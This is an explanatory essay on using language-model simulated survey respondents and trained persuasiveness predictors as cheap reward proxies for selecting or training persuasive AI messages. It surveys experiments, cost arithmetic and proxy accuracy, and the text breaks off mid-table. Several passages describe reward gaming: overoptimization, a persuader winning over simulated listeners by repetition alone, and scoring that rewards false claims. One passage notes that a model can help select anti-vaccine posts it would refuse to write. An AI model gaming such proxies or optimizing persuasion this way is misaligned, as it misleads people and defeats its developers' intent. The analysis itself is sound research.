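# Simulated respondents and learned persuasiveness predictors as cheap reward proxies

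## Why measured persuasion is expensive and what could replace it

Persuasion researchers usually measure how much a message, an advertisement or a conversation changes what people think by running a randomized experiment on survey respondents. Telling one message from a slightly better one takes hundreds or thousands of people. Language models can write thousands of arguments for the same policy at almost no cost. Picking the best of them, or training a model to write better ones, requires a score for each, and surveys cannot score arguments as fast as models can write them.

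Researchers have tried two cheap substitutes. One is a language model that answers the survey in place of people. The other is a model trained on the results of past persuasion experiments to predict how persuasive a new message would be. Either can serve as a *reward proxy*, a score used in place of the human outcome to select a model's outputs or train the model.

### How a persuasion experiment works

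*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant received one political issue at random and rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. Some then talked for about nine minutes on average with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

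The *treatment effect* is the difference in an average outcome between people randomly assigned to see a message and people assigned not to. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and afterwards the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 51. The treatment effect is 58 − 51 = 7 points. The treatment group's own rise of 8 points would overstate it, because the control group rose by a point without seeing the message. People reconsider, or place a slider a little differently the second time. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be.

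A *measured attitude change* is a treatment effect on people's own survey answers. Researchers can also measure intentions or behavior, but most studies measure attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons between language models and human persuaders, and ten of the twelve used an attitude measure.

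### What it costs to compare two messages

To compare two messages, a researcher puts the second message where the control group was. The number of people required depends on how far apart the true effects lie and on how widely people's answers vary. Take a true gap of 2 points. Answers on a 0–100 political scale have a standard deviation of about 25: in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, the figure lay between 25.4 and 26.0 in all three groups. By the usual conventions a study should detect a real gap four times in five (80% power) and should report a gap between equally good messages only one time in twenty (a 5% test). The number of people per message is then

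n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% test and the 80% power.

Asking the attitude question beforehand as well reduces the number of people needed. Most of the variation in the final answers comes from disagreements people had before they read anything, and a regression on the earlier answer removes that part. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². At r = 0.8, 2,450 people become about 880. A correlation that high is realistic. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) reanalyzes an experiment in which some participants watched the sitcom *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, and the before-and-after correlation in its placebo group was 0.83. Weaker predictors of the outcome help much less. By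 the approximation in *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023), a predictor with a correlation of 0.3 raises a study's power from 80% to only about 84%.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without an opinion question before treatment in six studies. Asking the question made estimates much more precise, with little or no bias. An old worry was that people who have just stated an opinion will stick to it to be consistent, which would shrink the effect.

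A difference of 2 points is worth detecting because gaps of roughly that size separate quite different approaches to persuasion. In the UK experiments, an instruction to argue from facts and evidence beat a plain instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added 0.43 points. Two drafts that one model writes under the same instruction may well differ by less than 2 points. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample, so detecting a gap of 0.43 points would take about 19,000 people per message, even when the analysis uses each person's earlier answer.

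Few studies are large enough for this. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) planned for 500 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations at 90% power. A 2-point difference on the scale above is only 0.08 standard deviations. Of the twelve comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, only three had at least the 1,760 participants that two messages need here.

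Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) paid participants $2.50 for a text conversation with a median length of 9 minutes and 16 seconds in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. At that rate, testing one message on 880 people would cost $2,200, before platform fees and staff time, and take about 136 hours of participants' time. Testing 10,000 outputs, a small number for a training run, would cost $22 million and require 8.8 million conversations, more than a hundred times the number of people in the three UK experiments.

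This sum somewhat overstates the amount of human feedback needed. Training does not require a reliable score for every output, since errors in individual scores partly average out over many updates. A developer could show each output to one person and use that person's shift as the score. But one person's shift, even after adjustment for the earlier answer, has a standard deviation of about 15 points, while the gap between the messages is only 2. Training would then need a vast number of outputs to learn from such noisy scores, each shown to a different participant who has not already heard the argument.

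### Two substitutes

A *simulated respondent* is a language model prompted to answer a survey question as a described person would. In the common procedure, described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), the researcher gives the model background characteristics, presents the experimental condition, and asks how this type of person would respond. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), prompts typically contain a participant's demographics, the question with its answer choices, and a request for output in a fixed format.

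For example, a prompt might describe a 46-year-old woman from Ohio with some college education who leans Democratic, give the text of a 200-word message in favor of a carbon tax, and ask for her agreement with the tax from 0 to 100. The model returns a number, say 62. The researcher repeats this for 500 profiles, which together make a *silicon sample*, and then runs the same profiles without the message. If the average is 58 with the message and 53 without it, the predicted treatment effect is 5 points. Some researchers extend the idea to dialogue with a *simulated listener*, a language model that plays the person being persuaded and reports its belief as the conversation goes on.

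Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) used language models to reproduce the treatment effects of a survey experiment on inflation expectations, at what they estimated was a thousandth of the human survey's cost. At the same ratio, $2,200 per message would fall to $2.20. A silicon sample also lets the same simulated person answer both with and without having read the message, which no human sample can do. But a bigger sample reduces only random error. If the model reacts to carbon-tax arguments in a way that people do not, 50,000 simulated answers will reproduce the mistake more precisely than 500. The mistake may also be hard to see, because a model can give plausible answers and still respond wrongly to the message, a mismatch named in the title of Li and Ji's (2026) *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*.

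A *persuasiveness predictor* is a model trained on past human outcomes to score how persuasive a new message will be. Hackenburg and colleagues built one from 56,283 conversations in which a language model had tried to persuade a real participant. It takes a conversation so far and a candidate next reply, and predicts how persuaded the person will be. Given three candidate replies, it might return 61, 64 and 58, and the system would send the second. Each past conversation records one person's noisy response and is weak evidence on its own, but the predictor can learn patterns across all of them. At $2.50 each, the conversations would cost about $141,000, which a developer pays once and can then score any number of new replies.

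The two approaches overlap. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated respondents on what participants in past experiments had done. Without this training, a simulated respondent needs no persuasion data and can be used for a topic or population that nobody has studied. A predictor is trained on real attitude change, but may have little basis for scoring a message unlike anything in its training data.

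### From a score to a reward

The simplest way to use a score is *best-of-n selection*, in which the system generates n candidate messages and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the language model that writes them. In the UK experiments, the predictor chose among at least 12 candidates at each turn, which made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive. A conversation of seven turns, about the average, therefore required at least 84 scores. Measuring 84 candidates on people, at $2,200 each, would have cost about $185,000.

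If scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, the highest-scoring of n candidates is expected to beat the average candidate by r × s × m. Here r is the correlation between score and true effect among the candidates, s is the standard deviation of their true effects, and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.63 for n = 12 and 1.87 for n = 20). With r = 0.3 and s = 2 points, choosing among 12 candidates gains about 1 point, choosing among 20 gains about 1.1, and choosing among a thousand gains only 1.9. So a mediocre proxy is still useful, but the returns from generating more candidates diminish steeply.

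Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the messages. The model produces several outputs, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This repeats, often thousands of times. A trained model whose scores serve as the reward, such as a persuasiveness predictor, is called a *reward model*. Unlike best-of-n selection, which only picks from what the model would have written anyway, reinforcement learning can lead the model to write messages it would almost never have produced before, including messages unlike any that the proxy's makers checked against people.

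A proxy therefore needs to be tested both on how well it predicts human effects for ordinary messages and on whether it still predicts them for messages chosen because they score well. Good predictions on ordinary messages don't guarantee good predictions on the chosen ones, since the normal-distribution arithmetic assumes that the link between score and effect is as strong at the top of the range as in the middle. Every proxy overrates some messages, and selecting for high scores favors those messages as well as the persuasive ones. *Overoptimization* means raising a proxy score past the point where the true outcome stops rising or starts to fall.

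An experiment by Moore and colleagues shows how this might happen with simulated listeners. They built a deliberately bad persuader that repeated the same sentence every turn, stating that the proposition was true (or false, depending on its side). Listeners simulated by prompting an ordinary language model moved an average of 0.076 further on a 0–1 belief scale for this persuader than for GPT-5. One listener went from 0.03 to 0.92 under repetition, but stayed at about 0.03 when GPT-5 argued the same side from the same starting point. No human participants faced the repetitive persuader, so the test assumes, fairly safely, that repetition alone would not move people that far. A model rewarded for moving such listeners could learn to assert claims without arguing for them. A test on ordinary, well-argued messages would not have exposed this problem.

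### Two ways to misread a correlation

Most tests of a proxy report a correlation between predicted and measured effects. That correlation depends heavily on which messages the researchers compare. The invented example below has two experiments with three messages each. The first is about an obscure local tax, and the second is about abortion, where people's views are harder to change.

| Experiment | Message | Predicted effect | True effect |
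|---|---|---|---|
| Local tax | A | 11 | 9 |
| Local tax | B | 10 | 10 |
| Local tax | C | 9 | 11 |
| Abortion | D | 2 | 0 |
| Abortion | E | 1 | 1 |
| Abortion | F | 0 | 2 |

The *pooled correlation* between predictions and true effects, taken across all six messages, is 0.94. The *within-study correlation*, which measures how well predictions rank rival messages that share one goal, is −1 in both experiments. The predictions correctly reflect that opinions on local taxes move more easily than opinions on abortion, but they rank the messages within each experiment in exactly the wrong order, so best-of-n selection with this predictor would choose the worst message every time.

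A reward proxy compares messages that share a goal, so the within-study figure is the one that matters for selection and training. The best-known figure in the field is pooled. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's simulated effects and 476 measured effects across 70 experiments. Pooled figures are still useful for deciding which topic or type of intervention to study.

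A proxy can also look worse than it is, because experiments measure effects with error that no proxy can predict. Suppose an experiment tests many messages on 100 people each, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for their earlier answers, each message's average has a standard error of 15/√100 = 1.5 points. (Error in a shared control group shifts all the effects equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.) The measured effects then have a variance of 2² + 1.5² = 6.25, of which 4, or 64%, comes from real differences between messages. Even a perfect predictor would correlate with the measured effects at only √0.64 = 0.8. Researchers correct for sampling noise by dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling, so an observed 0.40 becomes 0.50. The corrected value estimates the r in the formula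 for best-of-n gains, because those gains are in true effects.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling, and it becomes unreliable when rival messages have similar effects. If the true effects in the same experiment had a standard deviation of half a point, only 10% of the measured variance would reflect real differences, and the ceiling would drop to 0.32. An observed correlation of 0.2 would then be corrected to 0.63, although with thirty messages a correlation of 0.2 could easily arise by chance.

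## GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments

The 0.85 figure comes from a working paper that Hewitt and colleagues circulated in August 2024. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published the final version in *Nature* in July 2026. Both versions use an archive of 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their design and analysis plan before collecting data. The archive covers 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants in the *Nature* version, compared with 476 and 105,165 in the working paper.

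The archive draws on Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US program that runs social scientists' experiments on a representative panel. TESS experiments cover much more than persuasion. In one, participants read about Emily, a high-school graduate whose parents are both factory workers and who will attend a private university and leave without debt. They then rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to recommend that she study history.

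### From a prompt to a predicted effect

The researchers used the silicon-sample procedure from the previous section. GPT-4 answered as invented participants in each condition, and the difference between the average answers was the predicted effect. Each participant's profile listed age, gender, ethnicity, education, party and political ideology. Because a language model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the researchers averaged the answers over many wordings to cancel out the effects of any particular one. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted effects and the effects measured in the human experiments, using several hundred pairs.

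A treatment effect is the difference between two conditions, so any error that is the same in both cancels out. A simulation can therefore be wrong about public opinion and still right about a message's effect. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) compared three waves of a US panel survey with synthetic respondents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a far newer model than GPT-4. The synthetic results differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points on average. If simulated support for a policy is 12 points too high both with and without the message, the predicted treatment effect is exactly right. Pew's result therefore doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.85. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) and Li and Ji warn of the opposite problem, in which the simulated answers are realistic but the predicted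 effects are wrong.

### Memory, crowds and inflated effects

GPT-4 could have scored well on old experiments by remembering their published results. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted by the time its training data ended. The correlation was similarly high for these, so recall of the results can't explain it. Predictions from prominent open-weight models also correlated strongly with the human results.

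GPT-4's training data still included a great deal of research on similar questions, and applying that research to a new experiment is a legitimate way to predict its result. The research helps less with subjects that arose after training. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, expects the gap between simulated and real respondents to matter most for emerging issues, fast-moving events and populations that appear rarely in online data.

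The researchers also asked people to forecast the results. The working paper reported that GPT-4 equaled or surpassed the human forecasters, while the published version makes the slightly weaker claim that it matched the accuracy of pooled human forecasts. Pooling averages many people's guesses and cancels much of their individual error, so pooled forecasts are a harder benchmark than a single well-informed person. Combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes. For example, two forecasts that each correlate with the truth at 0.61, with unrelated errors, would correlate with it at 0.74 when averaged.

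GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large effects would be. It overestimated them by a factor of about two, and in the working paper, multiplying its predictions by 0.56 corrected for this. A predicted effect of 5 points becomes 2.8. Human forecasters exaggerated in the same way, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report on the study in the German newspaper *taz*. One possible reason is that anyone asked to forecast an experiment pays close attention to the sentence that differs between conditions, while many survey participants skim it.

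The inflation doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. It matters once the reward has a second component. Suppose a developer gives a message one credit per point of predicted attitude change and deducts three credits for each false claim. A false claim that raises the predicted effect by 4 points would then gain the message one credit overall. Training on the uncorrected score would therefore reward making that claim, although the real gain of about 2.2 points would be too small to offset the deduction.

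Inflated predictions also lead researchers to plan human trials that are too small. For a gap of 2 points between two messages, the formula in the previous section gave 2,450 people per message. If GPT-4's raw prediction is 2 points but the true gap is 1.12, the trial needs about 7,800 people per message.

### Ranking interventions that share a goal

Predicting effects is easier in a pooled archive than for a reward proxy, partly because the archive's effects run in both directions. Giving Emily large loans might make people less likely to recommend history, while a scholarship might make them more likely. If true effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, a predictor that outputs only +1 or −1 and always gets the direction right has a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with them. Predicting direction doesn't help a persuasion reward, because all the candidate arguments for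 a carbon tax, for example, aim to raise support for it, and nearly all of them probably do. The proxy has to distinguish a gain of 3 points from a gain of 4.

Differences between experiments also raise the pooled correlation, as they did in the invented example of the local tax and abortion. If 72% of the variation in true effects lay between experiments, a predictor that assigned every condition its experiment's average effect would reach a correlation of 0.85. These predictors are hypothetical, and GPT-4's predictions may well have been more informative than either's, but the pooled correlation doesn't show how much more.

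Megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions on the same outcome, provide a better test. One cited by Kolluri and colleagues tested 25 ways to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The interventions share a goal and a population and differ only in how they pursue that goal, so comparing them is much like what a reward proxy has to do.

The working paper reports much lower correlations for megastudies. In those that used surveys, GPT-4's predictions correlated with measured effects at 0.47, or 0.61 after correction for sampling noise. Those two figures imply that perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the measured effects at 0.77, so roughly 60% of the variation in measured effects came from real differences between interventions. In field megastudies, which measure what people do outside a survey, the correlation was 0.27.

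The table shows what these correlations mean for someone choosing a message. It assumes normal distributions, as the earlier best-of-n formula did, and a standard deviation of 2 points in the true effects. The middle column is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, the chance that the higher-scoring of two random messages has the larger true effect.

| Correlation (r) | Chance of picking the better of two messages | Expected gain from the best of 12 |
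|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (pooled, 70 survey experiments) | 82% | 2.8 points |
| 0.61 (survey megastudies, corrected for noise) | 71% | 2.0 points |
| 0.27 (field megastudies, uncorrected) | 59% | 0.9 points |

A developer who relied on the pooled figure would therefore expect about 40% more from the proxy than the survey megastudies support. A gain of 2 points is still useful, and is close to the advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found in the UK for arguing from facts and evidence. Correcting for noise would improve the field figure somewhat, but I leave the correction out because the ceiling differs from study to study.

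The *Nature* version extends this test to 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions again correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the main archive, and about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Matching experts is a respectable result on a task that people also find hard, but it doesn't make GPT-4 more useful as a proxy, because the gain from selecting messages by its predictions depends on the correlation itself.

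Drafts from a single language model are probably harder to rank than the interventions in a megastudy, which often come from different research teams with different ideas about what works. Suppose a proxy's predictions have a correlation of 0.61 with true effects whose standard deviation is 2 points. If the messages are more alike, so that the standard deviation is only half a point, and the proxy's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.19, and choosing the message the proxy ranks highest out of 12 gains 0.15 points.

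Evidence on field experiments from outside this study is harder to compare. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) applied an automated framework to 276 experiments from the economics literature and report that 78% of its predictions were correct. A model can often be right about whether an intervention works without being able to rank it against others with similar effects. The framework was less accurate on experiments that involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

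Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out which existing social media posts did more to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages and still help someone choose among existing ones. Best-of-n selection also separates writing from choosing, so a scoring model's refusal to write harmful text offers little protection if another model or a person supplies the candidates.

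### Differences between groups of people

GPT-4 predicted effects fairly well within most demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. It poorly predicted how effects differ between groups. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* lists the low correlations for these differences, including those by gender and ethnicity, as one of the study's main limitations.

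The two findings are compatible. Suppose a message moves Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 4, and the simulation predicts 5 for both. Each prediction is off by only one point, but the simulation misses the difference between the parties. Differences between groups are also hard to measure. When two groups each make up half the sample, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the full-sample effect. Even a perfect predictor would correlate less well with such noisy measurements, so noise in the human data partly explains the low correlations.

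A developer who wants to tailor messages to each listener needs a proxy that can predict these differences. Otherwise, training will favor messages that the model rates as appealing to, say, an older Republican woman, whether or not they appeal to her. The loss may be small, since tailoring added only 0.43 points in the UK experiments.

Pew's synthetic respondents were least accurate for Republicans, with an average error of 16 points compared with 14 for Democrats, whereas GPT-4's predicted effects were somewhat more accurate for Republican samples. The models and surveys differ, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that predicting a group's opinions and predicting what changes them are separate skills.

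### Training on past participants' answers

GPT-4 made its predictions without special training for the task. Kolluri and colleagues tested whether such training helps. They built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 TESS experiments. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Each training example gives a participant's profile, the text that person read and the question, and the model learns to produce the person's answer.

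Their main measure is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move to match the human distribution. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.205 on the unseen experiments, slightly worse than a predictor that treats every answer as equally likely (0.203). Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 26%, to 0.151. GPT-4o scored 0.174. Samples redrawn from the human data differed from the original data by 0.125 on average, which the researchers treat as the practical limit.

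However, accuracy in predicting individual people's answers, with partial credit for near misses, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Kolluri and colleagues explain how a better simulation can score lower on this measure. If ten men of the same age read the same text, and five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2, always guessing 1 scores 60%. Drawing guesses at random from the men's true distribution scores only 54%, although it reproduces the group perfectly. GPT-4o benefits from this effect because its answers vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama model.

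In a test closer to how a reward would be used, the researchers trained on three quarters of the conditions across their larger experiments and predicted answers under the rest. The Llama model's distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, which was below the practical limit for that test. The model could have improved this much without learning to score new messages from old ones. A message with a treatment effect of 2 points moves the average answer by only 0.02 on this scale, so a model could score very well by learning how people usually answer the question and predicting the same distribution for every message. Such a model would predict that all messages have the same effect.

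Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models may already capture how a change of condition affects answers, and that their errors are mostly in the baseline. If so, fine-tuning largely corrects an error that would cancel anyway when one condition's answers are subtracted from another's. The paper does not report how well the fine-tuned models predict treatment effects, so the SocSci210 results show that training produces more realistic respondents, but not whether it produces a better reward proxy. The dataset also comes from the same program as the 70 experiments used to test GPT-4, so anyone testing a SocSci210 model on that archive would first have to remove the overlap.

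### A filter for human experiments, or a replacement for them

Ashokkumar and colleagues recommend using simulation in addition to human studies. They assessed its use for pilot testing, choosing which interventions to test and identifying published effects that need replication. In a pilot, for example, a researcher could simulate responses to several versions of a vaccination message and drop the weak ones before paying for participants. They also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks.

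The figures for survey megastudies support this. If simulated respondents score 1,000 messages, the scores correlate at 0.61 with the true effects, and those effects again have a standard deviation of 2 points, then under the normal-distribution assumptions the top-scoring message should beat the average one by about 4 points. Testing the ten highest-scoring messages on 880 people each and keeping the winner would raise the expected advantage to roughly 5.5 points, for $22,000 at the earlier price of $2,200 per message. Testing all 1,000 on people would cost $2.2 million and raise it only to a little over 6 points. The human test adds so much because the ten finalists still differ in ways that the simulation missed.

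Reinforcement learning usually has no such final test at each step. A developer could periodically test a sample of outputs on people, but the megastudy results don't show how often that would be necessary, because the researchers who designed those interventions weren't trying to get GPT-4 to predict larger effects.

Critics accept much of the case for using simulated respondents in pilots but object to replacing human participants with them. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider simulated samples unreliable substitutes for people and develop ways to combine predictions with human data. Bickley cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which a model's plausible output leads researchers to think they have learned more than they have. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models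 as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes an unsettled debate over what such models predict.

Someone choosing between two vaccination messages can reasonably rely on accurate rankings without knowing why they are accurate, as long as the messages resemble the ones in the test. But training tends to produce unfamiliar messages, and a developer who doesn't know why the predictions work has little basis for judging when they will stop working.

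Josef Brüderl, a sociologist at LMU Munich quoted by taz, fears a degenerative process in which findings based on synthetic data shape the next generation of synthetic data. This could happen in persuasion research if researchers published simulated effects as findings and later models were trained on them. Those models' predictions would correlate more strongly with earlier simulated results without containing any new information about people. Researchers would need new human experiments to tell whether accuracy had improved.

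## Simulated changes of mind compared with real ones

GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the results of 70 survey experiments, but that figure doesn't show where simulated respondents go wrong. Finding out requires comparing them with real people who answered the same questions or read the same messages, as several teams did in 2026. Some of the errors they found would harm a reward far more than others.

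### When errors in opinion levels cancel

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) summarizes the test of synthetic respondents mentioned earlier. Each respondent was the "digital twin" of a real panel member, with an unusually detailed description that included the person's demographics, voting record and answers to 71 questions from an earlier survey. Claude Opus 4.6 took three surveys as each twin, one question at a time. The average errors on the three surveys were 11.3, 14.7 and 11.2 percentage points, and the error exceeded 15 points on about 28% of the nearly 300 questions.

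Such errors cancel in a predicted treatment effect only if they are the same with and without the message. Pew's results suggest several reasons why they might differ. One is that simulated support may already be too close to 100% to rise as much as real support. In the synthetic poll, 95% of Republicans had a favorable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real Republicans. A message that raised the real figure to 66% would have an effect of 8 points, but the synthetic figure can rise by 5 at most.

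Simulated samples may also lack the people a message would persuade. Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no synthetic respondent chose. Among real Americans, 11% think abortion should be illegal in all cases, compared with 0% of synthetic respondents. If an argument persuaded some of that 11% to accept exceptions, the effect would not appear in the simulation, which has nobody with that view to persuade.

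Simulated respondents also know more than real people. In one comparison, 98% of them could identify a First Amendment right, compared with 52% of Americans. A message that works by telling people something new may therefore score too low. That would be a serious mistake, because arguing from facts and evidence was among the more effective instructions in the UK experiments.

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) includes a case where subtracting an earlier simulated result from a later one doesn't give the real change. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while synthetic approval was 46% both times. The simulated respondents' profiles described people but not the events of those three months, so this was not a test of a message. In a persuasion experiment, the prompt contains the message, so the message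 can at least affect the simulated answers. But a model without information about how opinion has moved since its training may still mispredict how people would respond to an argument about a current controversy.

### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

Li and Ji measured both kinds of error on the same simulated people. They used an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 participants in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to a control group. Three interventions gave reasons, such as the statement that 99% of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. Four relied on imagination or emotion, including one in which participants wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. The other four appealed to group norms and loyalties, for example by presenting climate action as patriotic.

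The experiment measured three outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100. They could also do a task that led to the planting of up to eight trees, and the researchers converted the number of trees to the same scale. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each answered as every participant, using a profile of that person's demographics, possessions, political views and beliefs about the scientific consensus.

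Li and Ji distinguish *descriptive fit* (how closely simulated answers match real ones) from *causal fidelity* (how closely predicted treatment effects match measured ones). The table gives the average size of the error on each measure, in points, and includes a linear regression on participants' characteristics for comparison.

| Outcome | Error in | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku | Regression |
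|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Individual answers | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Belief | Treatment effects | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Policy support | Individual answers | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 | 13.9 |
| Policy support | Treatment effects | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Tree planting | Individual answers | 40.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 39.7 |
| Tree planting | Treatment effects | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

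Without any training examples, the language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regression did. Their errors on treatment effects for belief were two to four times as large as the regression's. The average belief they simulated was still within 0.7 points of the human average, so a simulation can closely match a population's average opinion and yet make large errors about how much a treatment changes it.

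Two features of the comparison make the models look worse than they are. The regression was fitted to data from people who had received each intervention, so its training data included the results it was predicting, and it couldn't predict the effect of a new message. The human effects are also noisy, because each country had only about 80 people per condition. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, even perfect predictions of the true effects would miss the measured ones by about 2.5 points on average. Gemini's error of 3.3 points on policy support is therefore close to the lowest possible, but noise can't explain errors of 6 to 13 points on belief.

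The error depended on the type of intervention, which is the most damaging result for using simulated respondents as a reward. The next table shows how much GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effects of each type, in points.

| Type of intervention | Belief | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination and emotion | +10.1 | +6.2 |
| Reasons | +8.1 | +5.5 |
| Group norms | +3.3 | +3.8 |

Uneven overestimates like these distort the ranking. On belief, the error favors imagination exercises over norms messages by nearly 7 points, which is large compared with the 2-point gaps discussed earlier. A developer who selected interventions by these scores would choose letter-writing exercises even when a norms message worked several points better. For tree planting, several of the predicted effects of imagination exercises had the wrong sign, so a reward based on them would have favored interventions that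 reduced planting or penalized ones that increased it.

One explanation is that the participants had to write the letter, while the model only read the instructions. Li and Ji argue more generally that people draw on lived experience that isn't in the text when they respond to such exercises.

The researchers also edited three of the interventions to remove their persuasive force, for example by replacing the claim that human activity causes warming with a remark that scientists are still studying the causes. This reduced the model's overestimate for belief by 4.5 points for the message on scientific consensus, 2.3 for one on changing norms, and only 1.2 for a letter from one's future self. No people read the edited versions, so the results show what the model reacts to but not whether it reacts correctly. Still, if most of an intervention's predicted effect remains without its persuasive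 wording, the score does little to help a developer improve that wording.

### Realistic answers as a guide to choosing a simulator

A developer often has survey answers before any experimental results, and may want to choose the prompt that best reproduces those answers. Li and Ji imitated this situation by testing five improved prompts on data from 5,093 people in the control group and keeping two. One includes the real answers of six similar participants from the same country and condition. The other has the model infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before it answers.

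The reasoning prompt reduced the average error in treatment effects by 34% to 41%, depending on the model. Predictions improved for belief and policy support. For one model, the error on belief fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points, while the error on tree planting rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.7. The prompt with examples made some predictions much worse. Claude's error on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, even though its examples included real answers from people who had received the same intervention.

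In a second climate experiment, covering 12 countries, the two criteria favored opposite prompts. The prompt with examples had the smallest error on individual answers (21.1 points) but an error of 19.3 on treatment effects. The reasoning prompt had the largest error on answers (29.7) but an error of only 4.3 on effects. Choosing the prompt with the more realistic answers would therefore have meant more than four times the error on treatment effects, the quantity a reward should measure. A third experiment, in 27 countries, showed the same reversal by much smaller margins.

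Realistic answers in a country also didn't indicate that the predicted effects there were accurate. The ten countries where GPT-4o-mini did best on individual answers and the ten where it did best on treatment effects had only Saudi Arabia and Venezuela in common, about the overlap expected by chance.

The simulated people's beliefs and behavior were also too closely correlated. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with tree planting. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and the reasoning prompt raised it to 0.75. A reward for changing simulated behavior would therefore largely duplicate a reward for changing simulated attitudes. Telling the model that behavior changes less and more slowly than attitudes didn't reliably fix this. For the letter from one's future self, it turned an overestimate into an underestimate.

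These models are small and older, and they were tested on a single subject. An average error in points also doesn't translate directly into a correlation between rival messages. Like other critics, Li and Ji accept using simulated effects to screen designs before a human study, but not to replace the study.

### 391 readers and their simulated counterparts

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested more capable models on individual changes of mind. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, read three comments from the Reddit forum r/changemyview and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they found them.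 The researchers randomly chose whether the set of comments was mostly in favor of the statement, mostly against it or fairly neutral.

Six models then simulated every participant. Each prompt contained the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual first answer, along with the same three comments. This produced 1,173 pairs of real and simulated second answers per model. Every participant read comments, so the study had no control group and measures changes of mind rather than treatment effects in the strict sense.

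| Model | Average difference (human − simulated) | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking comments |
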